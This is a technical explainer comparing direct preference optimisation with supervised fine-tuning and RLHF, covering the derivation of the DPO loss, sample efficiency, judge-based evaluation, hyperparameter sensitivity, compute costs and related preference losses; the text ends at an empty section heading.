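# Direct preference optimisation compared with supervised fine-tuning: sample efficiency, stability and failure modes

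## Learning from demonstrations and learning from comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, labelled to show which is better, and trains the model to favour the better one. Both come after pretraining, in which a developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but often fails to follow instructions. Developers commonly apply SFT first, then preference training such as DPO, but they still need to work out how to divide a limited labelling budget between the two and how each can go wrong.

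### The probability of a response

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To write a response, the software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

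$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. If the tokens of a three-token response have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.09 and log-probability about −2.4. Extra tokens can only lower these values, so any particular long response is very improbable, even an excellent one, and what matters in training is how the values change.

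SFT raises them for the demonstrations. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average negative log-probability of the example responses in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the demonstrations and so lowers the total probability of all other responses, but the loss does not specify which ones should become less likely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists some consequences. The loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. It also raises the probability of every demonstration, including poor ones. During training the model continues human-written text, but in use it continues its own, so it can reach contexts that the demonstrations never covered.

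### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, the chosen one and the rejected one. The label may come from a person or from another model. To learn from such labels, researchers need an assumption about how they arise, and nearly all of them use the model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference between two scores:

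$$\Pr(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The subscripts $w$ and $l$ stand for winner and loser, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

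The assumption is strong. *Lecture 8*, from a set of slides on preference data, notes that people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and can even form cycles on complex questions, while the model reduces all their dimensions to one number. The model also cannot distinguish a near-tie, where everyone hesitates, from a firm split between two groups with opposite tastes. Disagreement is common in practice. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team mostly paid for one label per pair and used the money to label more pairs.

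### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Before DPO, language models were usually trained on comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

It begins with SFT, in this case on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Next comes the reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained the network to minimise

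$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the resulting pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry formula turned into a loss: it is small when the network gives the preferred response the clearly higher score. In the last stage the SFT model writes responses to 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy towards higher scores.

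Left alone, that last stage would push the policy wherever the reward model happens to give high marks, sensible or not. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

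The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average, over responses written by the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for this divergence. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. DPO has the same objective, but trains the policy directly on the pairs with a classification loss on the policy's own probabilities.

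### Why researchers turned to comparisons

Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that labelled preferences are used because nobody can write down a precise loss function for what people want from an answer. Comparing answers is also easier for labellers than writing them. A person who could not write a good legal summary may still recognise the better of two, and Stiennon and colleagues expected the method to suit tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or time. Unlike a demonstration, a pair also includes an example of what to avoid. A model that learns from comparisons can in principle outperform the people who wrote the demonstrations, since it needs them only to judge answers.

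In early work, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked labellers to compare the output with summaries by the original posters. The labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. Ouyang and colleagues later found that labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

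Neither result shows that models learn more from a comparison than from a demonstration. GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned, so the InstructGPT figure reflects the combined effect of SFT and reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues' 175-billion-parameter model also beat an SFT model of the same size 73% of the time, but it was trained on the ranking data as well as the same demonstrations. The imbalance was larger in the summarisation work. The SFT models learned from summaries that Reddit users had quickly written for their own posts, while the feedback models also drew on thousands of hours of work by trained and supervised labellers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have put the same hours into writing good demonstrations, but say this was too expensive. Ouyang and colleagues add that comparisons may not be the most efficient signal, and suggest having labellers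 edit or criticise responses instead.

### What sample efficiency means

Sample efficiency is how much a model's behaviour improves for a given number or cost of training examples. Methods can rank differently by number than by cost, and the ranking can also change as the budget grows, so a claim that one method is more efficient should include both the unit and the budget.

The simplest way to measure the amount of data is to count examples. This makes experiments easy to reproduce, but it treats a pair as equal to a demonstration even though the pair contains two responses and roughly twice the text. Running SFT on the chosen responses alone is a useful control, because it holds the prompts and good answers fixed and shows what the rejected answers and the different loss contribute. Rankings complicate the count further. Four ranked responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, and Ouyang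 and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled those pairs together as if they were independent. Thirty-six pairs from one prompt are much less useful than one pair from each of 36 prompts.

The comparison can change when data is measured by cost instead of number of examples. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used GPT-4o to produce training data for school mathematics, paying $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference label. At those prices, $23 buys 10,000 demonstrations or about 21,000 labelled pairs. If a task needed 15,000 pairs to match 10,000 demonstrations, preference training would need more examples than SFT but cost less. For human work, they quote estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. These estimates come from two unrelated projects and put the price of a demonstration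 at between three quarters and one and a half times that of a comparison. Comparisons are therefore more reliably cheaper than demonstrations when a machine produces the data than when people do, at least on ordinary tasks. The gap could be far wider where a demonstration takes an expert an hour.

Reinforcement learning also takes more computation than SFT. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for the reinforcement learning stage (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second). The reinforcement learning stage therefore used about twelve times as much computation, though still little compared with the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3. DPO avoids much of the extra computation because the policy doesn't have to generate new responses during training, but it still has to process two responses per example.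 For models under 10 billion parameters, Raghavendra and colleagues treat the cost of computing as negligible next to the cost of labelling and count only the data.

### Where training starts

Experiments also differ in their starting point. Some apply each method to a base model, while others start with a model that has already had SFT and test whether the next thousand examples should be demonstrations or preference pairs.

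The starting point matters because preference training usually keeps the policy close to it. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a base model often answered school mathematics problems with only a word or phrase, even when the instructions asked for numbered reasoning. Preference training that starts there has to teach a new format while penalising the model for leaving the old one, which they call the cold start problem. SFT has no such penalty, so comparing the methods from a base model partly measures which is better at teaching a format. Starting after SFT removes that disadvantage but may favour preference pairs, because the model has already made the easiest gains from imitation, so a result from one starting point is weak evidence about the other.

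### How experimenters measure the results

Some tasks have answers that a program can check. Raghavendra and colleagues, for example, score mathematics by the share of correct answers. For open-ended writing the usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to a comparison response. The comparison response may be written by a human or generated by another, fixed model, and a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing which was used.

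Human judges are slow and costly, so most studies now use a strong language model as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) provided early support for this practice, finding that strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, has 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 Turbo writes the comparison responses and also estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

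Model judges tend to favour long answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending only on whether the prompt asked for brevity or detail. They correct for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model that wrote the response, the difficulty of the instruction, and the difference in length. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. After this correction, the same model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had applied a similar regression to their human judgements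 and found that length explained about a third of the gap between models trained on human feedback and SFT models at 6.7 billion parameters.

Length control can overcorrect, though. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), people preferred deliberately concise GPT-4 answers only 10.8% of the time, but the answers' AlpacaEval win rate was 16.0% before length control and 35.2% after it. A very short answer may lose because it leaves out something the reader needed, and a correction that attributes the loss to length alone raises its score too much. It is safer to consider both win rates alongside the average answer lengths.

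Even a judge with no taste for length distorts the score if it makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out by how much. Let $\theta$ be the true win rate, $q_1$ the chance that the judge recognises a real win and $q_0$ the chance that it recognises a real loss. The expected reported rate is then

$$(q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

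With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a true rate of 50% appears as 60% and a true rate of 60% appears as 66%, so a real difference of ten points shrinks to six. The models stay in the right order if the judge errs equally often on both, but may not if the errors depend on style and one training method changes style more than the other. Researchers can invert the formula to recover the true rate once they have estimated $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a sample that people have also labelled. On Chatbot Arena data, however, Lee and colleagues found that this wasn't worthwhile with any of the seven judges they tested, because using the same human labels directly for the evaluation gave a less noisy estimate. On AlpacaEval, an easier case, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile.

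Chance also adds error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each judgement 50 times and found that a single verdict matched the judge's settled verdict only 86.6% of the time, which leaves about 14 wrong outcomes in a test of 100 questions. Taking a majority vote over 11 trials cut that to about 5. Judges also confidently picked winners between responses whose scores were statistically indistinguishable when they rated each one separately. The choice of prompts adds further error. With 500 prompts, the number Raghavendra and colleagues used for summarisation, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about four points either way, before counting any error by the judge.

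## How DPO trains a model on pairs without a reward model

RLHF first fits a reward model to the preference pairs and then trains the policy against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single classification loss can do both at once. Each reward function has one best policy, and that policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. A developer can therefore rewrite a loss on rewards as a loss on policies and reduce it by ordinary gradient descent on the pairs.

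### From the objective to the best policy

For a policy $\pi$, let the log-ratio $h_\pi(x,y)$ be the log-probability of a response under $\pi$ minus its log-probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over the policy's own responses, so for any reward function $r$ the RLHF objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\, h_\pi(x,y)\right]$$

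Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[h_\pi(x,y) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm. The bracket is then the log of a fraction, with the policy's probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ on top and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ underneath. The lower part is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not sum to 1, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total fixes that. The total is the partition function:

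$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy, so bringing it in only shifts the objective by a constant. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between the policy and the normalised distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is that distribution itself:

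$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

When one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the difference multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7 with $\beta = 0.1$, but by only 1.2 with $\beta = 0.5$.

This step assumes that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. It also makes the much stronger assumption that the policy can be any distribution. A neural network has a limited number of weights and cannot set the probability of every possible response independently.

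Researchers knew this solution before DPO, but it was hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible responses of just 20 tokens.

### From the best policy back to the reward

Rafailov and colleagues' move was to read the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

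$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

This step is only algebra. The first term compares the best policy with the reference model on one response. The second term is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Substituting the expression above for both responses in a pair, the two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel:

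$$\Pr(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(\beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y_l)\big)$$

At this step, the derivation assumes the Bradley-Terry model and inherits all its weaknesses. It also requires both responses to answer the same prompt, because otherwise their partition functions would differ and not cancel. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses, though Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers use that version far less.

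The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the observed labels as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood, the same principle that RLHF uses to fit its reward model. It gives the DPO loss, where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio for $\pi_\theta$ and the average runs over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

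$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Computing the DPO loss for a pair takes four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the model being trained and under the reference model. The loss is about four lines of code.

### How far the equivalence with RLHF holds

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't, in principle, restrict which rewards DPO can learn. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, so they can be treated as equivalent. Each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and DPO finds that one.

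The proof again assumes that the policy can be any distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when the policy is more limited. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy chooses among them in the proportions $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, where $\theta$ is its only adjustable number. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes the first response more likely but makes the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

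Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first usually wins, so DPO raises $\theta$ to fit those labels, and the best response loses probability. With $\beta = 10$, $\theta$ settles near 0.1 and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97, even with unlimited and perfectly consistent data. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$ instead, because its second stage optimises the average reward directly. A transformer has billions of weights rather than one, but still far fewer than there are possible responses. The example proves that DPO and RLHF can produce different results when the policy is limited, but it doesn't show how large the difference is in a real language model.

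Rafailov and colleagues tested the equivalence on a task where they could measure both reward and KL divergence. They used a fine-tuned GPT-2-large to generate four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings, took a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and formed six preference pairs from each set of four. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO received the classifier's own scores. Since the two methods have the same objective, the difference must lie in how well each optimises it. The DPO loss can therefore work as the derivation predicts on a simple task, but its advantage over PPO may come as much from weak PPO implementations in 2023 as from any strength of DPO.

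### What the gradient does

Define the implicit reward of a response as

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\, h_\theta(x,y)$$

The term inside $\sigma$ in the loss is then the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

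Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the term with $y_w$ raises the log-probability of the chosen response and the term with $y_l$ lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, is the pair's weight. It is about 0.05 when the chosen response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and about 0.95 when it is 3 lower. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Some of these pairs will be mislabelled, and they get the same high weight as pairs that are correctly labelled but difficult.

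The gradient of the SFT loss is much simpler:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The loss for SFT on chosen responses has no term that lowers the probability of rejected responses, and no weight that shrinks once the model prefers the chosen response to the rejected one. Training therefore keeps raising the probability of every chosen response, including those the model already ranks far above their rejected partners.

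The weight is also the only place where the reference model enters the DPO gradient, because its log-probabilities are constants and disappear from the bracket when the loss is differentiated. Without the weight, training would keep raising the log-probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one, which can fall without limit. Rafailov and colleagues tried a loss of this kind, known as unlikelihood training, on summaries of Reddit posts. The resulting model produced little more than the word "when", repeated dozens of times. In DPO, the weight shrinks as the margin grows, so each pair contributes less to the gradient, though never quite zero.

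### A worked example

Take one pair and set $\beta = 0.1$. Partway through training, its log-probabilities might be these:

| Response | Reference model | Policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −39 | +1 | 0.1 |
| Rejected | −38 | −41 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is $0.1 - (-0.3) = 0.4$, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.4) = 0.513$ and the pair's weight is $\sigma(-0.4) = 0.401$. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are the same, so both implicit rewards are 0, the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$ and the weight is 0.5. Training has since widened the margin, so this pair's weight in the gradient is about a fifth smaller than it was at the start.

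The reference model made the rejected response about 7.4 times as probable as the chosen one, since their log-probabilities differ by 2 and $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The initial weight was still 0.5, as it is for every pair, because it depends on how the policy has changed from the reference model, and the policy had not yet changed. The policy now makes the chosen response 7.4 times as probable as the rejected one, so the odds between them have changed by a factor of 55. Because $\beta$ is 0.1, even this large change produces only a modest difference in implicit reward, which gives the chosen response a 60% chance of winning the comparison.

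Three quarters of the margin in this example comes from lowering the log-probability of the rejected response. The loss depends only on the size of the margin, so it would be the same if the two log-probabilities had fallen to −41 and −43, even though the chosen response would then be less probable than before.

### The reward that DPO learns

DPO omits the separate network that RLHF trains to output scores, but it still fits a reward to the same pairs under the same Bradley-Terry assumption. Descriptions of DPO as training "without a reward model" often lead readers to conclude that it involves no reward, which Lambert calls a common misunderstanding. Anyone with the policy and the reference model can compute the reward for a new response by subtracting its log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy and multiplying by $\beta$. Developers routinely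 monitor this implicit reward, and the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library lists its averages for chosen and rejected responses among the quantities recorded during a DPO run.

The implicit reward omits $\beta\log Z(x)$, so its values are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. Because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1, the implicit reward can rise for some responses only if it falls for others.

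The implicit reward can rank a pair correctly while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. If the policy in the example had reached only −39.5 and −38.5, the margin would be 0.1 in favour of the chosen response, but the rejected response would still be 2.7 times as probable. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that this happens often. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, and checked both rankings on held-out pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward ranked the better response higher 71.8% of the time, while the policy's own probabilities did so only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

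Two facts make that second figure less alarming. Before DPO, the model's probabilities ranked only 43.5% of the pairs correctly, no doubt partly because extra tokens lower the probability of a long answer however good it is. Users also see what the model generates, which is rarely either response in a test pair. Still, a high accuracy for the implicit reward shows only that the model has learned to shift probability in the right direction. It may not have shifted it enough to change which response it favours.

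Standard DPO learns only from the responses in the dataset. Unlike RLHF, it never uses its reward to score new responses during training.

### What the reference model and beta do

DPO measures how much training has changed each response's log-probability relative to the reference model. A 400-token response might have a log-probability of −300 and a 40-token one −35, mostly because of their lengths, so comparing those numbers directly would reveal little about quality. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability for each response removes this initial difference and leaves only what training has changed.

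The setting $\beta$ converts that change into reward. The table applies three values of $\beta$ to the log-probabilities in the worked example:

| $\beta$ | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.673 | 0.490 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.401 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the pair now has little further effect on the policy. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same movement has barely reduced the pair's weight from its starting value. To reach a margin of 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability that the chosen response is preferred, the gap between the two log-probabilities must shift by $1/\beta$. That is 2 units for $\beta = 0.5$, 10 for 0.1 and 100 for 0.01. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model than a small one does.

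Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and barely tuned either value. In 2024 Liu and colleagues found that smaller values worked better, up to a point. The Mistral model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 7.6% before DPO, 14.0% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 16.3% with 0.01, but it dropped to 12.4% with 0.005. Tulu 2, a second model of the same size, did best at 0.02, scored below its own SFT starting point at 0.01, and produced broken output at 0.005. The best value therefore differed between the two models, and halving it made both perform worse.

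Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) found the same sensitivity on a larger scale in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with a grid of values for $\beta$ and the learning rate (the size of each training step). At 4 billion parameters, the best combination beat the worst by about 295 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, equivalent to winning 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's whole improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst combinations made the model worse than it was before DPO. Good settings did not carry over reliably between model sizes or datasets.

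Mahadik and colleagues also found that the loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to the best settings. When they picked the combination with the lowest loss at each size, its chat quality was on average slightly more than halfway from the best to the worst. One possible reason is that losses at different values of $\beta$ aren't comparable. In the table above, the same policy has a loss of 0.673 or 0.127 depending only on $\beta$. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because even with $\beta$ held fixed, the relation between loss and benchmark scores was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

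In *Lecture 6*, Lambert describes the final distance from the reference model as static because the data and $\beta$ determine the best solution, whereas some reinforcement learning systems adjust the KL penalty during training. Real training stops before reaching that solution, so the learning rate and the number of steps also affect the distance. DPO needs an unusually low learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues used $3\times10^{-5}$ for SFT but tested DPO mainly between $1\times10^{-6}$ and $4\times10^{-6}$. Lambert recalls that open developers needed until the autumn of 2023, some months after the DPO paper appeared, to find data and settings that worked.

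The reference model is nearly always a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, but it can be a different model. Liu and colleagues tried two more capable models as references and found that these could improve the result, but only when they resembled the model being trained, for instance in architecture or pretraining data.

### Why DPO usually starts from an SFT model

The formula for the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response that starts with almost no probability is hard to make likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 raises a response's relative probability by a factor of about 22,000. That is ample for choosing between two plausible answers, but not enough for an answer in a format that a base model would produce once in a billion attempts. Raghavendra and colleagues observed the same cold start problem with school mathematics.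 SFT first makes such answers likely, and DPO can then train the model to prefer the better ones.

The second reason is that, in the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, the pairs contain the sort of text that the policy produces. The SFT model generates both responses in each pair, people label them, and the SFT model then serves as the reference. The implicit rewards therefore measure changes in responses the policy might give.

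Developers often reuse public datasets of responses from other models instead, as Rafailov and colleagues did. Their summarisation pairs came from a different SFT model with similar training, and they had no suitable SFT model for their dialogue experiments. In that case, they recommend SFT on the chosen responses, followed by DPO on the full pairs with the resulting model as the reference. They did this with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The extra stage brings the reference model closer to the unknown model that generated the responses, but it cannot make the two identical.

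### Memory and computation

For each pair, DPO runs both responses through both the policy and the reference model. *ORPO* (2024), which proposes a method without a reference model, counts this as four forward passes, against two for its own method. Backward passes, which compute the gradients, require more computation, but the reference model needs none because its weights never change. Training is usually estimated to take six arithmetic operations per weight and token, two of them in the forward pass, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also uses this estimate for DPO's policy. On that basis, SFT takes 6 operations per weight for each token of one response. DPO takes 12 for the policy's two responses and 4 for the reference model's, or about 2.7 times as many in total if all responses are equally long.

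*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports that three passes through the data on one H100 GPU take an estimated 11.0 hours with SFT and 32.6 hours with DPO. The two responses in each DPO pair share a prompt, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that the software processes that prompt twice unless developers arrange for the responses to share the work.

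The reference model also takes up memory. Because it never changes, developers can run it over the dataset once before training, store two numbers per pair, and then remove it. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for fine-tuning open models, used stored values to train a 70-billion-parameter model, and also processed the chosen and rejected responses separately to reduce peak memory. In tests, training losses were almost identical with and without these changes. Lambert estimates that using stored values saves about half of peak memory. The saving should be smaller when a developer trains all the weights with a standard optimiser, because the policy then also needs memory for gradients and optimiser data, while the reference model needs memory only for its weights.

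DPO uses more compute per example than SFT, but the DPO stage doesn't always use more compute overall. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, tested four learning rates for SFT, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. A full set of learning-rate tests for DPO took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job. The total depends on how much data each stage uses and how many settings the developer has to try, and DPO's sensitivity to $\beta$ and the learning rate increases the number of settings to try.

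DPO takes little compute compared with RLHF. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) count four models in a standard PPO system: the policy, the reward model, the reference model, and a critic that predicts future reward from a partial response. Training updates both the policy and the critic. The system also has to generate new responses at every step, one token at a time, which usually takes most of the training time. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and since the responses already exist, it can process all their tokens in parallel.

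*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that its main reinforcement learning stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, while continued pretraining, SFT and preference optimisation together used 327. In that stage, generating responses took 81% of the time per step for the 8-billion-parameter model. The responses were unusually long because the stage trained the models to reason at length, and it needed no reward model because a program could check the answers. RLHF on short chat answers would spend less time on generation and more on scoring. DPO also depends on generated responses, but developers need to produce them only once, before training starts, and others can reuse the dataset.

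## Related methods and what each changes

DPO treats each preference pair as a classification problem in which the model predicts which of two responses the labeller chose. Its logistic loss is one of many loss functions used for such problems. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) showed that DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC-HF, differ mainly in the loss they apply to the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. KTO departs further from DPO by learning from single responses instead of pairs, and ORPO and SimPO do so by dropping the reference model. Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but has the model generate new responses during training.

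### Three losses on the same margin

With $m$ for the margin, the general loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[f(m)\right], \qquad m = \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)$$

where $f$ is a convex function that slopes downwards at $m=0$, so that training begins by widening the margin. The table gives the three choices of $f$ and the push, $-f'(m)$, that each applies at four margins. A positive push widens the margin and a negative one narrows it.

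| Method | $f(m)$ | Push at 0 | At 0.5 | At 2 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| IPO (squared) | $(m-1)^2$ | 2 | 1 | −2 | −8 |
| SLiC-HF (hinge) | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient of DPO's loss shrinks as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, but it never reaches zero. The hinge loss has zero gradient once the margin reaches 1, and the squared loss reduces the margin if it exceeds 1.

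Near the start of training, the logistic and squared losses behave much alike. Tang and colleagues approximate each by a term that widens the margin and a penalty on the margin's square, which keeps the policy close to the reference model on the responses in the dataset. At the same $\beta$, this penalty is twice as strong relative to the first term for the squared loss as for the logistic loss, so a comparison that uses one $\beta$ for both methods doesn't restrain them equally. In a summarisation experiment where an 11-billion-parameter preference model was used in place of the true judge, they found that the squared loss did best with $\beta$ around 1 and most of the other losses with $\beta$ around 10, though the best results were similar.

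### Why one-sided labels are a problem for DPO

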